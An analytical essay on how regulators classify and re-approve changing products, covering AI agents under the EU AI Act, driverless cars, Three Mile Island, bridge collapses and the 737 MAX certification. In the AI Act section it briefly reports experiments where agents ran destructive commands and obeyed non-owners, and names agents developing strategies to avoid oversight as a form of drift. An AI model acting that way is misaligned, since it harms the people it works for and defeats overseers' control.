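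Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, was less confident, warning that the definition may not capture what agents do autonomously (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). Deleting a file is arguably none of the outputs the definition lists, which are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. But the list only gives examples, and deleting a file certainly influences a virtual environment, so the broader reading seems right.

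For example, a software company might use another firm's general-purpose model to build a covered agent that reads CVs, ranks applicants, books interviews and drafts rejection emails. The model's developer has the duties in the added chapter. The software company is responsible for the agent as a system, and must obtain the developer's documentation and allow for the model's known limitations.

The company then has to work out how many systems it is selling. Its agent may consist of a coordinator that delegates work to three smaller agents. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues thought this could count as one system or four, depending on whether the smaller agents were also sold separately. The draft guidelines, published in May, treat linked agents as a single system if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. The European Commission wants to stop providers from avoiding the high-risk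 class by splitting a product into parts that look harmless.

Recruitment is in Annex III, so the hiring agent is high-risk. As Angene (2026) points out in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, an AI tool that materially influences employment decisions may be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision. The Act exempts listed systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people, and ranking applicants almost certainly involves profiling. A separate tool that only booked interviews might be exempt. The company must complete a conformity assessment before it sells the agent, but it may do this itself, since biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III that can require an outside body.

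An agent that writes, tests and deploys code may use the same model and the same method of calling tools, but software development is not in Annex III, so the high-risk duties don't apply. The agent must still tell people that they are interacting with AI unless this is obvious. The Act also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, but InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν εκδίδει οδηγίες για τις υποχρεώσεις διαφάνειας της ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the Commission's transparency guidelines exempt source code. The guidelines also exempt background systems that have no direct contact with people from the duty to disclose.

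The coding agent meets the AI Act's definition but falls into almost none of the classes that carry duties, and other European laws fill only part of the gap. If the company sells the agent as software that connects to a network, the Cyber Resilience Act requires the agent to be secure against attack. But a secure agent can still destroy a customer's records without being attacked. The General Product Safety Regulation probably doesn't cover software that is not part of a physical product. Nannini and colleagues conclude that no European law requires the makers of such agents to ensure, before sale, that normal operation will not harm people.

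They also cite experiments by Shapira and colleagues on agents with email, long-term memory and the ability to run commands on a computer. The agents executed destructive commands and obeyed people who were not their owners. Coding agents typically have these abilities, but the Act classifies agents by the field in which a company offers them and, within a field, takes little account of what they can do. The field is still a reasonable guide to whose rights are at stake. A rejected job applicant may never learn why the software ranked her low, while a software firm can back up its files. But the field was a better guide to danger when software mostly gave advice and a person carried it out.

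An agent's class can also change while its code stays the same. Suppose an employer's personnel department starts using the coding agent to sort job applications. If this modifies the agent's intended purpose, Article 25 makes the employer the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. How much such use counts as a modification is unclear, and an employer could easily become a provider without noticing. The original provider may also be responsible if it never convincingly excluded such uses. Nannini and colleagues advise companies that sell general-purpose agents either to block the listed high-risk uses, by contract and technically, or to design for the strictest class they can foresee.

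Classification also determines who has to comply. In arbitration, an institution administers the case and a tribunal decides it. Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* reports a warning from sixteen arbitral institutions that the draft guidelines could impose duties on the wrong actors when arbitrators use AI.

### Agents that change after approval

Under European product law, products are assessed when they go on the market. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) argues that one evaluation at launch is not enough for AI, because developers update models, operating conditions change and feedback alters behaviour. It also recognises that repeating the full evaluation after every change can be prohibitively expensive. The law therefore needs a criterion for which changes require a new assessment. The paper is not independent of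 *AI Agents Under EU Law*, which Bisconti also co-wrote.

The AI Act does this with the concept of "substantial modification". It means a change after a system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The idea comes from general product law. Under the Commission's Blue Guide, its handbook on product rules, a software change produces a new product only if all of these conditions hold:

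- the change alters the product's functions, type or performance in a way that the initial risk assessment did not anticipate;
- the nature of the hazard has changed or the risk has increased;
- someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

A conventional software update fits this test well, because it has a date, an author and a version number. Suppose instead that the hiring agent keeps notes on which candidates recruiters liked, and after some months the notes lead it to favour graduates of two universities. The risk of discrimination has increased, but the provider had anticipated that the agent would keep notes, though not that they would have this effect. It is also hard to say when anyone made the modified agent available, because the same copy has been running all along.

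According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent that picks tools from a documented list, or learns within a session, is not substantially modified if the provider foresaw, tested and documented this behaviour. Retraining on data from use may be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not cover it. They find drift hardest to classify, such as when an agent accumulates memories that shift its behaviour, combines tools in ways nobody expected, or develops strategies for avoiding oversight. They think the deepest tension in the current framework is that the law is built around separate changes, while these systems adapt continuously.

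A provider cannot avoid the problem by testing every possible behaviour beforehand, because an agent with k tools and a chain of n steps can follow up to kⁿ different paths. Ten tools and six steps allow a million paths, and adding two more tools raises this to almost three million. Some agents can also find and connect to new tools while they run, so k can change and the original assessment may no longer match the tools in use.

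Monitoring is also difficult because an agent can respond differently to the same input on different runs. To distinguish drift from this ordinary variation, a provider needs dated records of the agent's tools, memory and operating rules, and a way to replay what happened. Without both, nobody can determine whether a substantial modification has occurred. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements, and so cannot lawfully go on the EU market.

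The reasoning is persuasive, because a company that cannot tell whether its hiring agent still behaves as it did when assessed has no basis for declaring that the agent remains accurate, robust and open to oversight. But "currently" is premature, since the high-risk duties for hiring systems now start in December 2027. Most providers in this class will also assess themselves, so a company would have to reach this conclusion about its own product. And apart from special rules for public authorities, the Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date only if their designs later change significantly. Read literally, this could exclude an agent from before that date that drifts because of its own memories, since its design has not changed.

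### A driver with hands and feet

American vehicle safety rules have had the opposite problem, because they included requirements that made no sense for some new designs. The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards were written for vehicles with a human driver, defined as the occupant seated immediately behind the steering control. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles under these standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and order recalls.

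In November 2015 Google asked NHTSA how its safety standards applied to a self-driving car with no steering wheel or pedals. Google didn't want to install them, partly because it feared that passengers would override the software and make the car less safe. Google had an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but it is plausible that a brake pedal would not help people who were not expecting to drive.

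NHTSA replied in February 2016 that it would treat the self-driving system as the driver, since none of the occupants could drive the car. This helped with standards that required only that the driver receive information or operate equipment. But the brake standard required a foot control, and NHTSA decided that it could not remove this requirement by interpretation, so Google would need an exemption or a new rule. Testing was a problem even where the new meaning of "driver" fitted. An inspector can sit in the driver's seat and check whether a warning light is visible, but this won't show whether software has registered the warning.

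The agency could thus stretch the meaning of a word, much as the Commission later did with "purpose", but it could not do the same with requirements that assumed a human body. Google had a strong reason to tell the regulator that the rules did not fit, whereas a company whose coding agent falls outside every class with demanding requirements has no such reason.

In March 2022, NHTSA amended its crash-protection standards, many of which had used the driver's seat or the steering wheel as a reference point. In vehicles without manual controls, the seat where a driver would have sat must now protect its occupant as well as a front passenger seat does. The new rule also drops steering-wheel requirements for vehicles that have no steering wheel, and exempts cargo-only vehicles from standards that protect occupants. It kept the purpose of the old standards but changed how they describe the car.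 However, it did not change the standards on brakes, mirrors and other equipment for avoiding crashes, so a car without pedals still could not comply with all the federal rules.

Manufacturers of such vehicles have therefore relied on exemptions. The main type lets a company sell up to 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. In 2020 Nuro obtained one for a small delivery vehicle that carries no people, so that it did not need mirrors or a windshield. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, instead certified that its vehicle met the standards although it had no steering wheel or pedals, and NHTSA opened an investigation. In 2025 the agency extended its exemption programme for research and demonstrations, which had covered only imported vehicles, to include vehicles made in the United States. Zoox received the first exemption under the extended programme that August. NHTSA closed the investigation,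 and Zoox agreed to withdraw its statements that the vehicle complied.

Exemptions let regulators examine a new design before it becomes common, but they leave the unsuitable rule in place for everyone else. In September 2025 NHTSA announced plans to amend the standards on gear-selection displays, windshield wipers and defrosters, and lamps to account for vehicles without manual controls. It planned to publish the proposals in 2026.

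The wiper standard is both too broad and too narrow for a driverless car. Wipers exist so that the driver can see the road, but software relies on cameras and other sensors, which may be mounted on the roof or bumpers and also get dirty. If NHTSA simply exempts driverless cars from the standard, manufacturers will be free of a pointless requirement, but the standard will do nothing to ensure that the sensors stay clean enough to work.

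## Hazard lists drawn up for an earlier design

A system's class usually determines which events its maker must guard against. The list starts with past accidents. Investigators work out what went wrong, a committee groups similar failures, and engineers add others they can foresee. For each group the committee chooses a severe example, such as a heavy user on the weakest rung of a ladder, and the maker must show that the design withstands it. The committee leaves out events that seem too unlikely, because no maker can guard against everything.

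A committee drawing up a hazard list judges what is likely from existing designs. A new design can pass every item on the list and still make a rare event common or introduce a new danger, as lithium-ion batteries did on the Boeing 787. The history of long bridges has several examples. A committee can also misjudge the designs it knows, which is closer to what happened at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where a stuck valve led to severe reactor core damage in March 1979.

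### The accidents a reactor had to survive

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed reactors partly by examining how they would respond to a set of imagined "design basis accidents". According to Rogovin and Frampton's *A Report to the Commissioners and to the Public*, the result of the NRC's own inquiry into Three Mile Island, the NRC sorted accidents into nine classes of increasing severity, and an applicant had to show that the plant could deal with the first eight. The NRC considered the most severe accidents, such as a melting core, too improbable to review.

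Most attention went to accidents where the reactor loses its cooling water. The fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so a core without water overheats. Applicants had to assume that a main coolant pipe breaks instantly and show that emergency systems could still cool the core. This was a reasonable way to check that the equipment also had enough capacity for a small break. But a small leak can last for hours, which gives operators time to misunderstand it, while a large break empties the system so fast that automatic equipment does nearly all the work.

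Two other rules narrowed the analysis. Under the single-failure criterion, each safety system had to keep working if any one of its components failed. The NRC also concentrated its review on "safety-related" components, which had to meet its design criteria, have backups and allow testing. Other components were exempt from most requirements. There were no precise criteria for the label, and the power company initially decided which components were safety-related.

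The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, or Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, found that this had led to circular reasoning. The plant had a relief valve that opened to let out excess pressure, and a block valve behind it that could close the same outlet. Each valve was classified as not safety-related because the other was there.

The block valve helps only if somebody knows that the relief valve is open. Suppose each valve fails to close once in a hundred times, and the failures are independent. If somebody always knows when the relief valve is stuck, the outlet stays open once in 10,000 times, which looks like a good reason to relax the requirements on both valves. If nobody knows, the outlet stays open once in a hundred times.

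### The accident

At 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. Without that water, the steam generators could not draw enough heat from the reactor's coolant, and the pressure in the reactor rose. The relief valve at the top of the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the coolant under pressure, opened as it should, but it stuck open when the pressure fell again. A light in the control room showed only that a signal to close had been sent, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed.

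An emergency system then began injecting water into the reactor automatically. The operators had learned to keep the water in the pressurizer at a set level. That level normally tracks the amount of coolant in the reactor, but a valve at the top of the pressurizer was open, so the level rose while coolant was escaping. Worried that the system was filling up completely, the operators cut the injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.

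The leak lasted more than two hours, and for long periods much of the core had no water around it. The Kemeny Commission estimated that the metal casing had failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. The hot casing reacted with steam to produce hydrogen, and within ten hours enough had collected in the containment building to burn or explode. When the NRC licensed the plant, it had agreed with the owner that hydrogen would not reach a significant level for weeks after a large pipe break.

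NRC inspectors later concluded that the accident would not have happened if the operators had followed their loss-of-coolant procedures. But the operators didn't realise they were losing coolant, so they thought those procedures didn't apply. The procedure for a stuck relief valve did not include the fact that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed the block valve.

Very little radioactivity escaped, and the main effect on public health was mental stress, but the commission expected the accident to cost at least $1 billion. It blamed poor training, a confusing control room and the NRC's way of defining safety. Applicants did not have to analyse accidents in which more than one thing went wrong at once, as had happened in this one. The commission wrote that the NRC's "artificial categories" had led the industry "to merely comply with NRC regulations and to equate that compliance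 with operational safety". In its *Overview*, it recommended ranking components by their importance to the safety of the whole plant.

### What the industry already knew

Thomas Pigford, one of the twelve commissioners, supported the report in general but disputed this diagnosis. In *Supplemental View*, he pointed out that experts had analysed and predicted small-break accidents before 1979. He also thought that the single-failure criterion was stricter than its name suggested. An applicant had to assume that a component fails and starts an accident, that the plant loses either its external or its internal power supply, and that one more active component fails, the one whose loss would do the most harm. The applicant also could not count on active equipment that was not safety-related to work in an accident. Pigford thought the analyses went wrong because they ignored how badly trained the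 operators were and how easily operators could defeat a working safety system.

The government's Reactor Safety Study had already found in the mid-1970s that small breaks were much more likely than the large ones in the design basis and could have the same consequences. The Kemeny Commission concluded from the study's figures that an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected within the roughly 400 reactor-years that American plants had accumulated. Rogovin and Frampton report that the NRC's licensing staff hardly used the study's methods.

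The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, had told Congress a month before the accident that about 440 reactor-years without significant harm to the public were an encouraging record, though too few to prove that large accidents were improbable. They were weak evidence about damage to the core as well. If such damage happens once in 400 reactor-years on average, the chance of seeing none in 440 is

e^(−440/400) ≈ 0.33

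so a third of the time the record would be clean by luck.

A similar incident had already occurred in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, the water level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency injection. Nothing serious happened, because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and the operators closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in a memo that at full power the same events could well have uncovered the core. An NRC official and an engineer at another power company raised similar concerns, but nobody told the plants what their operators should do.

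Pigford seems right about the easiest way to have prevented this accident. The commission found that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the injection running, even with the valve stuck open. A clear instruction after Davis-Besse might have been enough, without any change to the categories.

But the categories help explain why no instruction went out. The NRC published its account of Davis-Besse under the heading "valve malfunction" and left out that operators had interrupted the injection. In 1976 its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, had recommended further study of possible accidents, including improbable ones, before the second reactor at Three Mile Island began commercial operation. The staff labelled this a "generic" issue, meaning that several plants shared it, so the reactor could receive its licence two years later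 with the issue unresolved. Pigford himself criticised the failure to see that equipment outside the safety system could require that system to act too often. He did not blame the classification for this, but people who classify a component by what it does during an accident can easily overlook how often it might start one.

Three Mile Island is weak evidence that an old hazard list no longer fit new reactor designs. Reactors had become much larger, but the NRC's head of research, quoted by Pigford, knew of no way that size itself had made them less safe. The main problem was that the list gave too little weight to a danger specialists already understood.

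### When a minor effect takes over

Bridges are better evidence of what happens when a design changes. "Structural accidents and their causes", a 1977 paper by the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker, examined 143 accidents. According to Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle* (2013), they found that the designers in several famous collapses had provided the strength that accepted methods called for, but had unwittingly introduced a new type of behaviour. In early bridges of a given type, some effect has little influence on strength or stability. As engineers build longer and lighter versions, that effect grows until it determines whether the bridge stands. By then, engineers have often forgotten the assumptions behind their methods.

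| Bridge | Type | What brought it down |
|---|---|---|
| Dee, 1847 | Iron girders with ties | Sideways buckling of the girders |
| Tay, 1879 | Truss | Wind, among other factors |
| Quebec, 1907 | Cantilever | Buckling of parts under compression |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | Suspension | Oscillation in the wind |
| Milford Haven and West Gate, 1970 | Steel box girder | Buckling of steel plates |

Designers of suspension bridges in the 1930s treated wind as a steady sideways push. This push grows with the square of the wind speed. If a bridge can withstand it at 100 miles an hour, then at 42 miles an hour it bears only

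(42/100)² ≈ 0.18

or less than a fifth of that load. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in the state of Washington, collapsed in a wind of 42 miles an hour.

The static calculation leaves out the way a moving deck changes the force of the wind on it. In a much simplified model, the angle θ by which the deck twists obeys

Iθ″ + (c − aU)θ′ + kθ = 0

Here I is the deck's rotational inertia, k is its stiffness, U is the wind speed, c is the damping, which removes energy from the motion, and a measures how strongly the wind adds energy. While U is below the critical speed c/a, any twisting dies away. Above it, each twist is larger than the last, even in a steady wind, until something breaks. The deck's strength against a steady push does not appear in the equation, so increasing it would not change the critical speed.

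The damping is roughly c = 2ζ√(kI), where ζ depends on the type of construction. Lighter, narrower and more flexible decks therefore become unstable at lower wind speeds. The deck at Tacoma weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge in New York. If the bridges had been otherwise identical, the critical speed at Tacoma would have been √(6/31), or about 44%, of that in New York. The Tacoma bridge was also 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio in New York. But the two bridges had similar ratios of span to depth, so by that measure Tacoma resembled a successful bridge.

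Engineers had once understood the danger of wind. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied earlier bridges that wind had destroyed, and from the 1850s he and his contemporaries stiffened the decks of their own bridges with trusses and extra cables. Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian, writes in American Scientist (2004) that later designers thought Roebling's diagonal cables redundant and left them out. Brady adds that the stiffening had worked so well that by the 1900s failure from wind-driven motion seemed very unlikely. Designers therefore stopped considering the danger because earlier precautions had controlled it, and then dropped the precautions. Several bridges swayed unexpectedly in the late 1930s, and their owners added cables without fully understanding the cause. The official investigation found that the Tacoma bridge's design had followed accepted practice.

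### The thirty-year pattern

The gaps between the dates in the table are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. If such collapses happened at random, the gaps would probably vary far more. Sibly and Walker suggested that after about thirty years a new generation of engineers has lost touch with the previous one, but they offered the interval as a point for discussion rather than "a serious observation".

Their caution was wise, because anyone who picks a handful of cases from 143 accidents has a lot of freedom to find a regular interval. Some of the chosen cases also fit the explanation badly. None of the Tay Bridge's spans was longer than engineers of the time were used to, and the head of the inquiry called the bridge badly designed, built and maintained. At Quebec, the chief consulting engineer never visited the site. In *Analysis of Structural Failures*, Blockley (1977) assessed 23 major accidents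 and found that some form of human error was the dominant cause.

The pattern has also had one real test. In 1993 Petroski suggested that the next major failure would come around 2000, most likely in a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables that run straight to the towers. No such bridge collapsed. He then argued that two new footbridges satisfied the prediction, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris, which closed in 1999, and the Millennium Bridge in London, which closed in 2000. Both had swayed under pedestrians. Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse* suggested instead that a 2007 bridge collapse in Minneapolis might be the predicted one. If a temporary closure counts as a collapse and a delay of seven years is acceptable, the theory is hard to disprove.

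The footbridges are better evidence for the mechanism than for the interval. Walkers push slightly sideways with each step, and designers had safely ignored this force. On these long, light bridges, the pushes came at close to the deck's natural frequency. Once the deck began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance and pushed harder.

A collection of failures cannot show how often extending a successful design leads to disaster, because it omits the extensions that worked. Cable-stayed bridges kept getting longer, and engineers fitted dampers when the cables vibrated, so heeding the warnings may have prevented a collapse. *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (Petroski, 2012) reports the conditions that Sibly found before the major failures: longer spans, more slender structures, more confidence in analysis or smaller safety factors. These conditions are more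 useful to a regulator than a predicted date of failure, although many sound bridges must have met them too.

### From listed accidents to calculated risks

After Three Mile Island, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to set their own standards, and the Kemeny Commission called for a systematic review of operating experience at all plants. Putting the lessons into practice took longer. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that plants had not yet made and 389 that the NRC had not yet verified.

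The list of accidents became a more pressing problem when companies began to design reactors that use coolants other than ordinary water. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that the older rules were largely tailored to large water-cooled reactors, and that Congress told the NRC in 2019 to write rules that would suit other types. These rules, known as Part 53, took effect in April 2026 as an optional route to a licence. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), Part 53 grades components instead of simply dividing them into safety-related and non-safety-related, much as the Kemeny Commission had wanted.

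Part 53 relies heavily on probabilistic risk assessment, the method used in the Reactor Safety Study. Analysts trace the sequences of failures that could follow each initial event and estimate how likely each sequence is. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings*, notes that the assessment must cover novel fuels, coolants and configurations. The method would have drawn attention to small breaks in the 1970s, but it is less reliable for a reactor with little operating history, and the calculated risk leaves out any sequence nobody has thought of.

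In July 2026 the NRC proposed to extend this approach to its older rules. The proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would define which events belong in the design basis, with numerical thresholds in accompanying guidance, and let applicants propose alternatives to many fixed criteria. The agency hopes to finish the rule around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

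The large pipe break may also come off the list. Draft NRC guidance from late 2025 would let applicants treat breaks at certain locations as beyond the design basis. Idaho National Laboratory (2026) proposes going further by removing the sudden, complete break of a main coolant pipe altogether, because operating experience, inspections and methods for detecting leaks before a break show that it is extremely unlikely.

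Engineers also pointed to a long record without failures when they left the stiffening out of suspension bridges. The argument for reactors is stronger because it includes a study of how pipes fail, and because the draft guidance would still require applicants to show that the consequences of a break were acceptable. But emergency cooling that can handle the largest break may also help in accidents that nobody has listed, and a calculation of the risk from pipe breaks does not include that benefit.

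Before Three Mile Island, the NRC set aside a request for more accident studies from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. It is now narrowing the committee's work. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that, unless significant objections arrive first, the committee will concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues from February 2027. It will also lose its authority to recommend a new rule and receive a response within 90 days.

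## Approvals carried over through successive changes

In many industries, a company that changes an approved product shows the regulator how the new version differs from the old one. The regulator examines the differences, and the old approval covers everything else. This approval by comparison makes sense for a product with a good record, because re-examining unchanged parts is expensive and seldom turns up problems. It also makes improvements cheaper. An aircraft maker that had to requalify a whole design to install a better warning system might keep the old system.

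But each comparison covers a single step, and a successful product may go through many of them.

### How small losses add up

Suppose a design starts with a safety margin M₀, and each new version loses a share d of the margin it inherits. After n versions the margin is

Mₙ = M₀(1 − d)ⁿ

If each version loses d = 3% of the previous version's margin, 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74% of the original margin is left after ten versions. Suppose the regulator orders a full review whenever a version has lost more than 5%. It will never order one if it compares each version with the one before, because each loss is only 3%. Comparing with the original would lead to a review at the second step, when the total loss reaches 5.9%.

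Margins need not shrink in this way, since many changes make a product safer. The calculation matters when losses are too small to notice or affect something nobody measures. Changes that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. A reviewer who has cleared ten changes one at a time has not considered the 45 pairs they form, or how each change might interact with the unchanged parts.

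### The Changed Product Rule

Until the early 1940s, an American aircraft manufacturer needed a new type certificate, the approval for a design, even to fit an alternative engine, according to *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (1997) from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). This was no great burden while safety standards changed slowly. Once they began to change quickly, the requirement could discourage manufacturers from changing a design, so the government began requiring a new certificate only for extensive changes. By 1997 the FAA had recognized that each model in a series might differ little from its predecessor while the last differed substantially from the first, so many newly built aircraft did not have to meet recent standards.

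The agency responded with the Changed Product Rule of 2000. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026) describes the rule. If a change is so extensive that the regulator would have to investigate nearly the whole design again, the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate, and the entire aircraft must meet the latest standards. Otherwise the manufacturer can amend the old certificate, and only the change and the areas it affects must meet the latest standards. Even these may meet an older standard if the change is not "significant", or if the newer standard would be impractical or add little safety.

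The original text required the manufacturer to show that the "changed product" complied. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2012) amended this to require the manufacturer to show compliance for the change and the areas it affects. The agency said it had always intended and practised this. But Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, commented that the amendment altered how much weight a change carries relative to the entire product, according to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013).

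### A stronger MCAS on the 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967, and in March 2017 it approved the fourth generation, the 737 MAX, by amending the same certificate. Two of the new aircraft crashed soon after take-off, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA then asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls.

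The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule. FAA staff had never doubted that the MAX qualified for an amended certificate. The reviewers thought the process worked well for discrete changes but dealt poorly with cumulative effects, interactions between systems, and human factors, meaning how people perceive and handle the aircraft.

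All of these weaknesses affected the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). This software moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing introduced it because the MAX might otherwise have failed the handling requirements in tight turns at high speed. During flight testing, the company extended MCAS to low speeds, where the aircraft behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall. The review's covering letter says this changed MCAS from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive one. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the maximum stabilizer movement per activation had risen from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

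MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. The sensor was the same as on the previous 737 and none of the changes affected it, so the rule, which covered only areas affected by a change, did not require Boeing to reassess it. Yet both accidents appear to have involved an interaction between this sensing system and MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the rule also cover areas that affect the change.

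Boeing's safety analysis also depended on how fast a pilot would react. FAA guidance told test pilots to allow one second for recognising a fault and three more before correcting it, and manufacturers had come to treat the total as a prediction about airline pilots. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move

4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. At the same rate, MCAS needed about nine seconds to reach 2.5 degrees. The reviewers found no studies that supported the four-second figure. In one NASA experiment, working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. Private pilots in FAA studies sometimes took minutes.

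The three-second assumption dates from at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. The guidance kept that number even as automation became so reliable that crews had less reason to watch it. A test pilot, moreover, knows which fault is coming and what to do about it.

Nobody singled out MCAS for extra human-factors scrutiny either, so certification included no human-factors tests of whether it was adequate. The FAA had a modern rule on whether crews can safely use cockpit equipment, but Boeing did not identify MCAS as equipment subject to that rule. The guidance on when a change requires a new certificate did not help, because it covered large structural changes but not software or the crew's role.

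A new type certificate would have brought in newer standards, including those on crew warnings, but it might not have prevented the crashes. The four-second assumption came from guidance that also applied to new designs, so a new certificate would not have removed it.

### Departures from guidance and undue pressure

The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found problems that had little to do with categories. For example, a failure of MCAS classed as "hazardous" was supposed to have a probability of no more than one in ten million. The safety assessment reached this figure by multiplying the probability of the failure by one in a thousand, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range. A failure probability of one in 10,000 was then sufficient:

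10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

The reviewers said this was not standard industry practice. In their view, the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for showing that a system is reliable enough.

They worded some other criticisms more cautiously. They thought MCAS and related features might be a stall-identification system. If so, the design departed from accepted guidance, because a single failure could activate the system. They also noted that Boeing had evaluated one failure over a limited part of the flight range, which "may not meet the intent" of the guidance.

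The FAA had delegated much of the compliance checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. This arrangement is common, and the reviewers did not object to it in principle. But Boeing's organisation for this work had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers. The FAA at first kept the approval of MCAS-related safety documents for itself but later delegated that too. The reviewers found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees, and the FAA office had reached a similar finding from its own interviews. Employees unsure about a technical question had to try to resolve it inside Boeing before turning to the FAA's experts.

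The FAA knew that MCAS existed but not how much Boeing had expanded it. Boeing had not updated its certification plans to show the extension to low speeds. The draft crew manual no longer described MCAS, so the board that decides on pilot training was not fully aware of it either. The reviewers believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

These failures are hard to separate from approval by comparison. Because the MAX was an amendment, many of its certification documents were revisions of those for the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them. An engineer reading any one of them would have seen a small edit to a familiar system. Better communication might have prevented the crashes under the existing rule, but the rule made good communication harder. The covering letter's remark that compliance with every applicable standard "does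 not necessarily ensure safety" was about complex systems in general, and was not a finding that the MAX met every standard.

### Reforms since the crashes

In December 2020 Congress ordered the FAA to improve the process for amending certificates. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022) presents the proposals an international group of regulators made in response. The most important was to judge whether a change is extensive by comparing the new version with the design as first certified, unless the manufacturer had since shown that a whole later version met the standards then in force. Congress had also asked whether certificates should have a fixed date after which nobody could amend them. The research organisation MITRE advised against this and suggested instead that the most safety-critical standards be identified and manufacturers be given less room to negotiate over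 them.

A committee drawn mainly from industry then tried to turn "extensive" into something an engineer could check. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2024) proposed that an airliner should need a new certificate if its accumulated changes meet at least three of these criteria:

- a different main configuration or overall construction, such as a low wing instead of a high one;
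- a large change to the airframe, such as a fuselage more than 40% longer;
- changes across critical systems that extensively alter the aircraft's architecture or the way the crew interacts with it;
- engines that work on a different principle;
- a change of more than 45% in thrust or maximum take-off weight.

How many of the criteria the 737 MAX 9 meets depends on which earlier model it is compared with. It is about as long as the 737-900ER, the model it replaced, and 4% heavier at take-off, so it meets none of them on that comparison. Compared with the original 737-100, it meets two, because it is 47% longer and 77% heavier. Whether it also meets a third depends on whether fifty years of changes to the cockpit count as extensive. MCAS alone probably would not have counted, because the committee would exclude individual systems that leave the wider architecture unchanged.

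Committee members generally opposed comparing a product with anything but the version it is based on. They argued that a manufacturer close to the limit might avoid worthwhile changes, and that a new certificate also brings requirements unrelated to airworthiness, such as those on noise. These are real drawbacks, but the members' companies would bear them, and the 1997 analysis had already explained why comparison with the latest version misses drift. The committee did develop a version of its test on the assumption that regulators would insist on an older starting point. It found that, under its test, a few past projects could have needed new certificates.

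None of this had become law by the summer of 2026. The FAA had hoped to update the rule and its guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025, as Broderick reports in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*. But in July 2026 the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* was still recommending revisions to guidance from 2016 that would define terms such as "substantial change" and "affected area". It also proposed that manufacturers keep expanding the list of affected areas as they learn more about a change.

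The FAA has finished a different reform, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect that September and replaces criteria from 1970 for analysing how system failures could endanger an aircraft. Modern systems are more closely integrated, so a hazard might not be covered by rules written for separate systems. The new rule therefore applies more consistent criteria to all of them. It also requires manufacturers to limit the danger from hidden failures that become catastrophic in combination with another failure. An advisory group had recommended such an update in 2001, Europe had begun to adopt one in 2003, and the 737 MAX reviewers had urged the FAA to hurry. The rule only partly addresses the problems with the MAX, because exceptions in the Changed Product Rule can still allow a derivative aircraft to meet older standards.

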